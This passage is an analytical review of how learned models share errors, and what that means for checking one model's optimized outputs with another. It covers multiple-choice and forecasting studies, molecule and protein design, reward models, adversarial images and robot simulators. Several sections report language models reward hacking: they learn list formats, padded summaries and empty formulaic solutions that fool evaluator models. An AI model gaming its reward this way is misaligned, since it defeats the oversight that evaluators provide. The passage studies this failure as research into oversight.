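*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. On a separate leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. These percentages exclude questions that either model got right, so they don't measure how often a second model repeats a given mistake.

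Choosing models from different developers did little to reduce shared errors. In the 71-model data, two models from the same company were only 2 percentage points more likely to share a wrong answer, after allowing for their accuracy. In the larger set, having the same company raised the likelihood by about 7 points and having the same base architecture by about 8. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

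The multiple-choice format may inflate agreement. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that each of 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, as would happen if the questions required the same knowledge and some models lacked it. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern stayed with the letters when Ali rotated the options, and it depended mostly on one small model. After allowing for guesses, the remaining structure was barely detectable.

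Models' errors can be correlated even in probability forecasts, which don't involve choosing a lettered answer. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The pairwise correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, with a mean of 0.77. Removing questions whose answers had probably leaked into the training data barely changed this. At a correlation of 0.77, three forecasters are equivalent to 1.2 forecasters with uncorrelated errors. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, a shared bias that the correlations don't measure.

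Part of the correlation between the three models' errors is luck, so Spiro goes too far in concluding that they act as a single oracle with noise. Two people who forecast a hundred fair coin tosses at 50 percent have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, even though neither has made a mistake. The human forecasters on Metaculus had about half the models' average squared error, so a good part of the models' error was avoidable, but the study doesn't separate that part from the luck. The typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters that Spiro compares with the models' 0.77 come from earlier research on other forecasts.

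Estimating a fixed quantity involves no luck of this kind. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions whose answers people can only estimate roughly. They measured errors in powers of ten and split each one into three parts:

error = the model's overall bias + its usual error on that question + the variation of that answer.

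A typical model's usual error on each question accounted for 91 percent of the variance. Thirty answers from one model were therefore equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones, and averaging them reduced the error by a median of 1.7 percent. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, averaging them would have reduced the error by 74 to 79 percent.

Using different models helped only a little. The correlation between two models' usual errors averaged 0.83. It fell to between 0.60 and 0.69 when Fortuna and Bertalanič limited the influence of extreme questions and removed the tendency of all 15 models to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Errors were not clearly more similar within a model family than across families. A team that mixed five similarly accurate models had 6.6 percent less error than teams that each used only one of those models, but none of 4,928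 mixed teams was significantly better than a team made only from the most accurate model.

When five copies of a model could see and revise each other's answers, the spread among their answers fell by 93 percent, but their shared error stayed almost the same. Similarly, if two teams compared and adjusted their world models' forecasts before the check, the teams could end up agreeing without being more accurate.

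Some of the correlation may come from the questions themselves, since a wrong answer key gives every model the same apparent error. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5 percent of the answers as doubtful, and removing them made little difference. The models were small or medium-sized and ran without extended reasoning, so the figures may not hold for today's best models.

Model families mattered more in *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026), a study of 17 models, from eight families, that answer questions about images. Across 20,001 questions, the correlation between two models' scores averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. Based on the full table of correlations, the 17 models were equivalent to about 2.9 independent voters. On 2.5 percent of the questions, the most accurate model was right but the others outvoted it. Giving each family one vote recovered about a third of the accuracy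 lost on those questions, but lowered accuracy on the much more common easy questions, which cancelled the gain.

| Study | Task | Shared error | Effect of a different developer or family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues (71 models) | Multiple-choice questions | Same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong | About 2 points less agreement |
| Spiro | Forecasts of events | Correlation of 0.77 | Every pair already had different developers |
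| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Rough numerical estimates | Correlation of 0.60–0.69 after adjustments | No clear effect |
| Bugaud | Questions about images | Correlation of 0.53 across families | 0.14 lower than within a family |

The measures differ too much to rank the tasks by them. In every study, though, models shared a lot of error, and choosing them from different developers or families removed little of it.

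### Whether better models are more alike

If more capable models were more likely to make the same errors, checking one model against another would become less effective as both improved. In Kim and colleagues' data on 71 models, a typical pair gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both models were wrong. The study's regression implies a rate of about 74 percent for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

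Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for chance. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time would be both right or both wrong on 82 percent of questions even if their errors were independent. The correction therefore takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the most that could have been left:

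κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

If the two models matched on 91 percent of questions, κ would be 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version of κ also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose clearly with accuracy, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis suggested that switching to an architecture like Mamba might not be enough to reverse the trend.

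Faulty answer keys could produce part of this trend. Suppose the key is wrong for 3 percent of the questions, and good models answer those questions correctly. The questions would make up less than a tenth of the apparent errors of a model that scores 60 percent, but nearly a third of those of a model that scores 90 percent. Two models that score 90 percent would give the same "wrong" answer to all of them.

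The finding that stronger models make more similar errors is well supported for multiple-choice tests, but it doesn't hold for every task. On programming problems, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied language models' error in predicting the next piece of text, dividing it into a part that shows up as disagreement between models and a hidden part that doesn't. Both parts shrank as models grew, but the hidden part shrank faster. In one family of models that differed only in their seeds, their fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces the disagreement by 31 percent and the hidden error by 42 percent. A growing share of the error would then show up as disagreement, although that depends on an uncertain estimate of how predictable text is in principle.

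The carry-over formula requires the correlation across candidate plans, but these studies measured answers to ordinary questions. A figure such as 0.77 from them therefore doesn't show that an equally accurate checking model would repeat 77 percent of an exploited error. None of the studies tested a model that predicts the results of actions over many steps, and none used an optimizer to pick the inputs. Models built by two robotics teams that record their own machines might share less error than two language models trained on the same web pages, or more if both teams download the same public recordings. The icy road would not affect a correlation measured on warm days, but an optimizer looking for the fastest winter route could choose it every time.

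## Optimized designs and answers judged by a second learned model

Correlations measured on ordinary questions may not hold for inputs chosen by an optimizer. Drug designers, protein engineers and language-model developers have run versions of this test, because they search for candidates that score well in a learned model and then score the results with a second model. Each model predicts a single outcome, such as whether a molecule will act on an enzyme, rather than forecasting a long sequence of actions, so the optimizer searches for a molecule, protein or answer instead of a plan.

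When a design or answer is optimized against one model and scored by a second, the conclusions that can be drawn depend on what the two models had in common, how hard the optimizer searched, how much of the first model's score reappeared in the second, and whether anyone checked the result against a laboratory test or a known answer. That check is often missing. If the second score is lower than the first, at least one model is wrong, but only that check can show which.

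### Three scores for each molecule

In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) designed molecules to act on three proteins: JAK2, EGFR and the dopamine receptor DRD2. For each protein, they had 667 to 842 laboratory-tested molecules, of which 40 to 140 were active.

They split each data set into two halves with the same proportion of active molecules and trained three random forests. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which votes "active" or "inactive", and its score is the share of trees that vote "active". The three forests gave every molecule three scores:

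- The optimization score came from a forest trained on the first half. The optimizer tried to raise this score.
- The model control score came from a forest trained on the same half with a different random seed.
- The data control score came from a forest trained on the second half.

If the optimization score rises and the model control score doesn't, the optimizer has found a quirk of one particular forest. If only the data control score lags, the quirk comes from the first half of the data. Both control forests fully qualify as checking models because the optimizer had no access to either.

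The team ran three optimizers ten times on each protein. One mutated and recombined molecules, one was a neural network that wrote molecules as text and retrained on its best attempts, and one moved a swarm of points through a compressed map of chemical space. The optimization score rose in every case, but both control scores lagged behind it, and the data control score sometimes stalled or fell. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the work, notes that the gap was larger for the control trained on separate data than for the one trained with a new seed. Many of the high-scoring molecules contained reactive or unstable groups that a chemist would have rejected immediately.

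Renz and colleagues concluded that the optimizers had exploited biases in the model and its data. They advised stopping a search when the control scores stop rising. This advice is useful, but following it makes the control scores part of the search.

### The same gap without an optimizer

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, tested whether the three forests agreed on ordinary molecules, which had not been checked in the original experiment. They held back a tenth of each data set, enlarged this held-out portion about tenfold with close chemical variants, and scored these molecules with all three forests.

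The forests' scores differed widely. For EGFR, the ordinary molecules with the highest optimization scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, had data control scores below 0.2. This is not very surprising, since each forest was trained on only about 18 active EGFR molecules.

Langevin and colleagues then worked out what control scores to expect if the optimizers had done nothing worse than pick high scorers. For each optimized molecule, they drew control scores at random from ordinary molecules with a similar optimization score. In symbols, the expected distribution at step t of the search is

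P(control score) = Σ P(control score | optimization score = s) × Pₜ(s),

where Pₜ(s) is the share of molecules at that step with optimization score s. The observed control scores never fell below the range that held 95 percent of these draws. The biases that the original study had blamed on the optimizers were also visible in ordinary data. For two of the three proteins, for example, ordinary molecules with high optimization scores already resembled the first half of the data more than the second.

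This is expected from the carry-over formula, since even sorting a list selects on a noisy score. But the test was lenient, because the 95 percent range describes individual molecules, while the observed scores were averages over whole runs. An average can be well below its expected value and still fall inside a range that wide. The paper acknowledges that the optimizers may also have exploited biases, but its conclusions are worded more firmly.

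The check rejects a molecule that scores 0.55 in one forest and 0.2 in another, whether the optimizer or the small data set caused the gap. Agreement between the forests is more dangerous because a bad molecule can then pass the check, and the forests did agree in the second half of the study.

Langevin and colleagues built two new tasks in which the forests agreed on ordinary molecules. For the enzyme ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and put one from each pair in each half. For JAK2, they doubled the number of trees to 200 and required every final branch to contain at least three molecules. They also started the optimizers from the held-back molecules instead of a random collection. This time the control scores stayed close to the optimization score throughout the search.

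They found this reassuring, and in one respect it is, because better models had fewer errors of their own to exploit. But the pairing also gave the two ALDH1 forests near-duplicates to learn from, which would make them share errors as well as correct predictions. The neural network's molecules were still strange, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds, and the control forests scored the optimized molecules about as highly as the first forest did. The forests were predicting activity, not stability, so the odd structures don't prove the predictions wrong, and nobody made the molecules to test them.

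### A check that joins the objective

Chemists often check a designed molecule in another way, with a retrosynthesis program that looks for a series of known reactions that would produce it. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (Guo and Schwaller, 2024) compares several design methods on this measure. One earlier method optimized only a docking score, a quick estimate of how tightly a molecule fits into a protein. The retrosynthesis program found no route to any of that method's top 100 molecules.

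Guo and Schwaller put the retrosynthesis program into their own optimizer's objective, and the program then found routes for 77 to 91 percent of the best molecules, depending on the setup. They stress that a route found by computer doesn't guarantee the chemistry will work.

Drug-likeness, a score from 0 to 1 based on properties such as size and solubility, shows the effect more clearly because only the objective changed. The score averaged between 0.36 and 0.52 when the objective contained docking and retrosynthesis, and between 0.67 and 0.79 when it also included drug-likeness. Before it was added, drug-likeness was an independent check that showed a weakness in the molecules. Some of the improvement is presumably real, but a developer who adds every available check to the objective has none left to measure how much.

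### Proteins designed with one predictor and screened by another

The evidence is better for proteins, because laboratories can make and test hundreds of designs. A binder is a protein designed to attach to a chosen target, for example to block a receptor. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold2 uses the amino-acid sequences of the binder and the target to predict how they will fit together, and gives confidence scores for the predicted contacts. Designers treat high confidence as a sign that the pair will bind.

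Some design methods optimize against the predictor directly, repeatedly changing an arbitrary sequence to raise the predictor's confidence. Protein designers call this hallucination. *One shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025) describes a system that generates binders using AlphaFold2's weights. Its designs succeed in the laboratory 10 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the target. Other methods use one network to generate a backbone, a second to choose a sequence that should fold into it, and a structure predictor to filter the results. ByteDance Seed (2025), whose PXDesign project includes methods of both types, reports hit rates of 20 to 73 percent on five of six targets. So optimizing against a learned model doesn't have to produce designs that merely exploit its errors.

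Before paying for a laboratory test, a designer can run the finished sequence through another structure predictor. The second predictor is usually closely related to the first. Nearly all structure predictors were trained on the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured protein structures, and several of the best known, including Protenix, Boltz-1 and Chai-1, follow the design of AlphaFold3.

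Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) warn in *ProtDBench* that hallucination could settle on sequences that score highly in the predictor but have no biological meaning. A checking model from a similar family might then overrate the same sequences, even if it has different weights. This is plausible, but they leave testing it systematically to future work.

A learned model has done well at checking designs made with a different kind of model. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* describes design campaigns against four targets. The team started with Rosetta, a program that estimates the energy of a protein structure largely from physical formulas, and generated about two million designs for each target. They tested roughly 15,000 chosen by physical measures and roughly 5,000 that AlphaFold2 had rated well. Al-Janabi, in *Deep learning improves de novo protein-binder design*,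 reports that adding AlphaFold2 or a similar predictor, RoseTTAFold, raised the success rate nearly tenfold over the original energy-based method. Rosetta had selected the designs for low energy, so they had no particular tendency to exploit errors specific to AlphaFold2.

At least one bad design passed a filter more closely related to its generator. *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion* used a generator descended from RoseTTAFold and a filter adapted from RoseTTAFold's successor, RoseTTAFold2. One antibody fragment against the virus that causes COVID-19 attached at the intended place but in the wrong orientation. AlphaFold3, released after the design work, predicts the real orientation and would have led the team to reject the design. This is one case examined in hindsight. AlphaFold3 is also more accurate on antibodies, so its different origin may have had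 nothing to do with its correct prediction.

### What laboratory tests say about the second opinion

The largest comparison of predictors so far is *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 3,766 laboratory-tested designs against 15 targets. It re-predicted every design with AlphaFold2, AlphaFold3 and Boltz-1 and judged the resulting scores by average precision. This is the share of binders in the ranked list down to each true binder, averaged over all true binders. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a random one gets roughly the overall hit rate.

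The best measure, a confidence score from AlphaFold3, had 1.4 times the average precision of a commonly used score. Adding physical measures, such as the estimated binding energy and how closely the two surfaces fit, improved the predictions further. *Beyond Structure and Affinity*, from April 2026, found that features from models trained on natural protein sequences were also associated with success in ways that structure scores did not capture. Both results suggest that a second measure can be useful when it draws on a different kind of information.

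Liu and colleagues examined how much the predictors overlap in the true binders they find. They used an older collection of binders designed with an energy-based method, which no AlphaFold model had filtered, and kept the 1 percent of designs that each predictor rated highest. The predictors found largely different true binders, and very few binders were in the top 1 percent for several predictors at once.

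That result suggests that the predictors err independently when they reject good designs, so a second predictor with a veto would have rejected most of the binders that the first had found. It doesn't show whether two predictors approve the same bad designs, which is the error that matters here. The result also comes from designs that nobody had optimized against any of the predictors.

The most informative data on optimized designs come from Anthropic's *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026). Two AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, ran whole design campaigns without human help on any design decision. They generated at least 350 backbones per target, scored candidates with three structure predictors, put most of the designs through further rounds of computer optimization and delivered a ranked list of 30. Two outside laboratories tested 1,320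 designs against 15 targets, and 354 (27 percent) bound.

After the campaigns, Shanehsazzadeh scored the designs again with ten predictors, seven of which had played no part in the ranking score.

| Predictors | Average precision |
|---|---|
| The three used to rank the designs | 0.52 |
| Seven others | 0.57 |
| Random order | 0.31 |

The seven unused predictors still separated good designs from bad ones after a search that had favoured designs the other three scored highly. This is direct evidence that checking optimized designs with a second model has some value. The difference between 0.57 and 0.52 is much weaker evidence. An average of seven predictors has an advantage over an average of three, and selecting on the three had already narrowed the range of their scores, which makes any score worse at separating the remaining designs. The seven also weren't completely independent of the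 design process. One was a version of AlphaFold2, and about a tenth of the tested designs came from a variant of BindCraft, which optimizes against AlphaFold2.

The failures are more worrying. None of the 90 designs against the bacterial protein MBP bound it, although a known binder did in the same assay. Only 3 of 90 designs bound a second target, and 1 of 30 bound a third. The median confidence scores for these three targets were between 0.68 and 0.70, compared with 0.72 for the growth factor VEGF-A, where 54 of 90 designs bound.

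Those scores come from the three predictors that guided the selection, so they show errors that related models can share. Two are versions of ESMFold2, but the third, Protenix v2, comes from a different developer. The group's scores could rank designs against one target fairly well and still give almost no indication that every design against another target would fail. A developer with a single plan to approve is closer to the second situation, because there may be no alternatives to rank.

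### Reward models that differ only in their seeds

Language-model developers face the same problem with reward models. A reward model is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to give higher scores to answers people would prefer. When developers train a language model to raise this score, the language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

In 2022 Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate parts of a preference data set, optimized a language model against one, and scored the result with the other. Both scores rose, but they diverged as the language model moved further from its starting point. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues argue that this experiment probably understated the problem, because both reward models were built from base models with the same pretraining data.

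To measure how much of the error came from each stage of training, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained a small language model from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. The resulting 25 reward models for each task and model size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary comparisons.

In one experiment, a reward model picked the best of n summaries of an online post, and the other reward models scored its choice. The next table gives results for the largest models, which have three billion parameters. The percentages, calculated from the published averages, show how much of the rise in the first model's score also appeared in the other models' scores.

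| Summaries compared | Rise in the first model's score | Repeated by models with the same pretraining | Repeated by models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 90% | 76% |
| 8 | 1.48 | 89% | 76% |
| 64 | 2.21 | 89% | 76% |

The percentages barely change as the search gets harder, as the carry-over formula predicts. The 76 percent includes the real improvement in the summaries as well as the shared error, so it is not an error correlation.

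The difference between the last two columns is easier to interpret. All the models were about equally accurate, so real improvements should raise their scores by about the same amount on average. The extra 13 percentage points in the third column must be error from a particular pretraining run. A new pretraining seed removes this error, but it remains if only the fine-tuning seed changes. Neither change removes error from the architecture, text corpus or preference data, which all 25 models shared.

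Averaging five reward models helped for the same reason. With 64 summaries to choose from, a single reward model's choice beat the untrained policy's summary 85.3 percent of the time, as judged by a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. Five models with the same pretraining raised the win rate to 87.3 percent, and five with different pretraining raised it to 90.0 percent.

Reinforcement learning optimizes much harder than best-of-64, and averaging the reward models' scores reduced the resulting damage to the summaries but didn't prevent it. The strength of the optimization depends on a penalty for moving away from the original language model. With the smallest reward models, cutting this penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the judge's score from −0.46 to −1.78 for a single reward model, and from −0.34 to −0.82 for the average of five with different pretraining.

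Even these figures may be too favorable. Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on the preference data, to judge the results for the largest reward models. By its ratings, further optimization lowered quality in more cases. A judge trained on the same preferences as the reward models had overrated some of the optimizer's outputs, just as a checking model with the same training data would.

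Some exploits worked on every reward model. Assistants trained to be helpful started to answer in lists. About 8 percent of the answers in the preference data were lists, but the proportion rose to about half for language models trained against three of the five reward models, and for one trained against all five together. Summaries of online posts doubled in length and copied more of the original. Training against a reward model for factual accuracy instead produced short summaries that left out numbers, leaving less room for error. According to the paper, the optimizer moves the answers far from the training examples, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same mistaken direction.

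The reward models in these experiments are small and old, and five models that differ only in their random seed have about the least variety a group can have.

### Training against four evaluators

A more recent experiment used evaluators from different developers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (January 2026), Rentschler and Roberts trained a language model on school mathematics problems without giving it the answers. An evaluator read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator assigned to "Yes". The true answers were available for measuring accuracy.

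At first, accuracy rose from about 30 percent to more than 90 percent, close to what training on the true answers achieved. But after much longer training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic text that had little to do with the problem, such as claims that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or the final answer repeated many times.

Rentschler and Roberts then replaced the single evaluator with four, the model being trained and three frozen models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral, and averaged their rewards. The reward rose more smoothly, but the same late collapse followed. The language model had found empty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly. This happened even though averaging logarithms is a strict way to combine rewards, because a single low probability reduces the average sharply. An evaluator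 that gives "Yes" a probability of 1 percent contributes −4.6, against −0.1 for one that gives it 90 percent.

Giving the evaluator a small share of the correct answers helped more than adding three evaluators. Accuracy remained stable when the evaluator's instructions included the correct answer for 10 percent of the problems, and declined only slightly with 1 percent.

The experiment shows that models from four developers share errors that an optimizer can reach, at least among models of this modest size. It doesn't test a hidden checking model as a safeguard, because all four evaluators helped to steer the search. A fifth evaluator, left out of training, might have rejected the empty solutions.

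The experiments line up as follows.

| Experiment | What the models shared | Search | How far the second score followed | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renz and colleagues | Method, and for one control the data | Three optimizers, ten runs each | Lagged, and sometimes fell | None |
| Langevin and colleagues, new tasks | Method, and for ALDH1 near-duplicate data | The same three optimizers | Closely | None |
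| Shanehsazzadeh | Mostly the same archive of structures | At least 350 backbones per target, then further optimization | Unused predictors still ranked designs better than chance | 27% of designs bound |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Architecture, text corpus and preference data | Best of 64 | 76–89% of the rise | None, only larger models as judges |
| Rentschler and Roberts | Their place in the objective | Long reinforcement learning | The combined reward kept rising | Accuracy collapsed |

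Only two of the five rows have a ground truth, and neither includes a frozen checking model that the search never used and that came from outside the family of models guiding it. Without a ground truth, we can't tell shared knowledge from shared error. Research on image classifiers fills some of this gap, because people can easily check what a photograph shows.

### Why an input that fools one network often fools another

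An attacker can calculate how each pixel in a photograph of a dog affects a classifier's output, then adjust the pixels slightly until the classifier labels the photograph a cat. People see no difference. The altered photograph, called an adversarial example, is a pure exploit because the optimizer changes the classifier's score while the photograph still shows a dog.

Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that many of these pictures also fool networks with a different architecture or networks trained on a separate part of the data. An attacker can therefore optimize a picture against their own network and use it on one they have never had access to. As with other shared errors, keeping the checking model secret doesn't prevent this.

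*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) proposes a reason why separately trained networks share such odd errors. It argues that images contain faint patterns that predict the label but that people don't perceive. A network trained for accuracy uses any pattern that helps, so two networks trained on similar images learn many of the same faint patterns, and an attacker who alters those patterns misleads both. If adversarial examples came instead from random quirks in one network's weights, they shouldn't work on another.

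To define this, suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and let f(x) be a number that measures some pattern in image x. The pattern is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0.

It is robust if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

The troublesome patterns meet only the first condition. Ordinary test images contain no such changes, so using a fragile pattern improves test scores as much as using any other.

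Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea with a deliberately mislabelled data set. They numbered the ten classes in a standard collection of small images, altered each image slightly until a trained network put it in the next class, and labelled it as that class. Every label in the new set looked wrong to a person. They then trained a fresh network on these images alone and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

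The fresh network got about 44 percent right, where guessing would get 10 percent. It can't have learned this from the visible objects, which would have led it to the wrong class every time, so the faint patterns added by the alterations must have carried real information about the classes. The same paper compared several architectures and found that those that learned most from one network's faint patterns were also fooled most often by that network's adversarial examples.

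Later tests have narrowed the claim. In a 2019 reply titled *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Preetum Nakkiran constructed altered images that fooled one network but not others like it. When he relabelled these images and trained new networks on them, the networks learned nothing useful about normal images. So both explanations are right about some exploits, since some depend on errors specific to one model and fail against a second, while others depend on patterns that both models have learned.

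Li and colleagues found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that the faint patterns are much less useful to networks trained with other objectives, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They regard the patterns as shortcuts specific to one way of training. This fits with what Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found, that changing the training objective reduced the overlap in errors more than changing the architecture did.

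The same thing could happen to two world models of a robot that lifts boxes. Suppose in nearly all the recordings, the box rises soon after the gripper closes. Both models may learn to predict success from the gripper closing and give little weight to whether the box is between the fingers. An optimizer searching for a quick plan might choose one that closes the gripper in empty air beside the box, and both models would predict a successful lift.

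An attacker on an image classifier can set every pixel separately, whereas a planner can change a world model's input only through its choice of actions, which leaves fewer ways to trigger a fragile pattern. But the planner's changes don't have to be small, and it can search for one that works across many steps.

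## Robot policies trained in one simulator and run in another

Many robotics teams already use something close to the safeguard. After training a policy in one simulator, they run it in a second before risking an expensive robot, which they call a sim-to-sim test. In the earlier experiments, each molecule or written answer received a single predicted score, but a walking robot acts about fifty times a second, so the second simulator has to predict the outcome of hundreds of actions in a row.

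*Humanoid-Gym* (2024), a training framework for two-legged robots, describes the usual order. Developers train the policy in Isaac Gym, an NVIDIA simulator that runs thousands of copies of the robot at once on a graphics processor. They then test the policy in MuJoCo and finally run it on the robot without further training ("zero-shot"). *From Language to Locomotion* (2025) follows the same order with the Unitree G1 humanoid, using Isaac Gym for its speed and MuJoCo for its more realistic dynamics. Newer tools such as *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) run the same control code in the sim-to-sim check and on the robot, so a bug in that code may show up before the robot moves.

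In this arrangement, Isaac Gym is the planning model and MuJoCo is the checking model. MuJoCo only has to run the policy, not train it, so developers can use a slower and more careful simulation. Humanoid-Gym describes calibrating MuJoCo until a leg swinging back and forth followed nearly the same trajectory in simulation as on the real robot. MuJoCo's joint movements were then closer to the real robot's than Isaac Gym's were. By the carry-over formula, a more accurate checking model repeats less of an exploited error even if ρ stays the same. But a leg swing is ordinary motion, so matching it is weak evidence that MuJoCo accurately simulates the slips and collisions an optimizer might exploit.

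### What two physics engines have in common

A physics engine computes how bodies move when forces act on them and when they touch. The engines that robotics teams use most treat a robot as rigid parts connected by joints, and they all have to approximate contact. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains two of the approximations. MuJoCo lets bodies overlap slightly and pushes them apart over several time steps. PhysX, NVIDIA's engine, tries to remove the whole overlap within one step.

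Simulators with different names can run on the same physics engine. Isaac Lab, the successor to Isaac Gym, uses PhysX, and so does SAPIEN, a simulator used in several robot benchmarks. A team that trains a policy in one and tests it in the other changes the software around the engine, but both simulate contact in much the same way.

Using different physics engines still requires care. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) fitted three engines to recordings of a real cube tossed onto a surface.

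| Engine | Best-fitting friction | Average position error | Average rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 0.10 | 13.5% of the cube's width | 16.5° |
| MuJoCo | 0.22 | 25.1% | 21.7° |
| Bullet | 0.36 | 14.9% | 16.5° |

The best friction value for the same cube was 3.6 times as high in Bullet as in Drake. This value seems to compensate for other approximations in each engine, so copying it from one to another could make the second engine's predictions worse. Drake and Bullet also had the same average rotation error, but that doesn't show whether they mispredicted the same tosses, which someone using one to check the other would need to know.

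Two engines often load the same robot description file, which lists the mass and shape of each part and the limits of each joint. If the file overstates the strength of the knee motors by a fifth, both engines may simulate a jump that the real robot can't make. Files for everyday objects can also cause shared errors. Pham (2026), in *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects*, notes that collections of 3D objects typically give an object's shape and hinges but not its mass, friction or damping, so somebody has to fill these in, and a wrong guess affects every simulator that imports the file.

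*PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) runs several simulation engines side by side and deliberately configures them all from one specification of friction, masses, motor settings and robot description. This makes the scenes comparable, but any wrong number in the specification introduces the same error into every engine.

*SimEX* (2026) makes its two simulators differ much more, because the second one stands in for a real robot. They have different physics code, contact solvers, object models, rendering and system parameters. An AI coding agent improves the robot's behaviour without seeing the second simulator's code or internal state, but it does see whether each attempt succeeded, as it would with a real robot. Because these results guide the agent's search, the second simulator can't also serve as a held-out check.

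### An error that belongs to one engine

Zhou and colleagues traced a contact error from its source to its effect on policies' scores. In one RoboTwin benchmark task, a policy puts a can in a basket and lets go. During one attempt, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single physics step, although the robot wasn't touching it. The can flew out and the benchmark recorded a failure. Zhou and colleagues call this a contact artifact, meaning motion that starts at a contact and that neither the robot nor gravity can account for.

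The failures occurred because PhysX reported contact between the can and the basket when they were not touching. In 99 artifacts on this task, the median reported overlap was 21.5 millimetres, but in the 35 episodes that the team traced, the surfaces were about 15 millimetres apart. A fixed threshold in the engine's distance calculation made it mishandle the small pieces of a thin wall. With the smaller threshold from a later version of PhysX, one policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts at five container tasks, compared with 89 before. The simulated ranking of five policies also then matched their ranking in tests on a real robot, whereas the original engine had ranked a different policy first.

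A second engine would have exposed most of these errors. When the team placed the can in the basket at 300 positions with no robot present, PhysX ejected it 91 percent of the time and MuJoCo 5 percent. But RoboDojo, a benchmark that uses another PhysX-based simulator, also had artifacts in 7 of 40 episodes with one policy. MuJoCo's advantage also depends on its settings. With a faster contact response, it ejected the can 42 percent of the time.

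The artifacts distorted scores in both directions. On the five container tasks, one policy failed in 40 episodes that contained an artifact, and 21 of these passed when the team replayed them with the ejection slowed down. Errors like these would cause false rejections. Another 19 episodes succeeded despite an artifact, in some cases because the can landed back in the basket. Ten of these failed when replayed the same way, so the artifact may have helped the policy. The audit also found objects that stuck to an open gripper. Zhou and colleagues tested finished policies and did not search for plans that exploit these faults. A policy that learns by trial and error in such an engine might well find some, as the hide-and-seek agents did in MuJoCo.

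### Comparisons with real outcomes

A policy that passes in MuJoCo and then walks on a robot shows that the procedure can work, but it doesn't give the false acceptance rate, which requires knowing how many passing policies fail in reality. A search found few studies that compare results from a second simulator with real outcomes.

The most direct comparison is from smart homes rather than robots. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a simulator to check commands to household lights, then sent the same commands to real lights in front of a camera. The simulator passed all 240 trials, but in 42 of them the camera showed that the light had not yet changed when it should have. Every light eventually reached the right state, so the simulator's error was leaving out a delay of less than a second.

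The team then ran 160 of these cases in a second simulator built by other people. Its clock ticks every tenth of a second, which is too coarse to evaluate the 40 cases with the shortest delays. In the other 120, its results always matched the first simulator's, including in the 21 cases where the camera had recorded a failure. Requiring commands to pass in both simulators lowered the share of false acceptances from 18.75 to 17.5 percent, and only because the second simulator had produced no result for a quarter of the cases.

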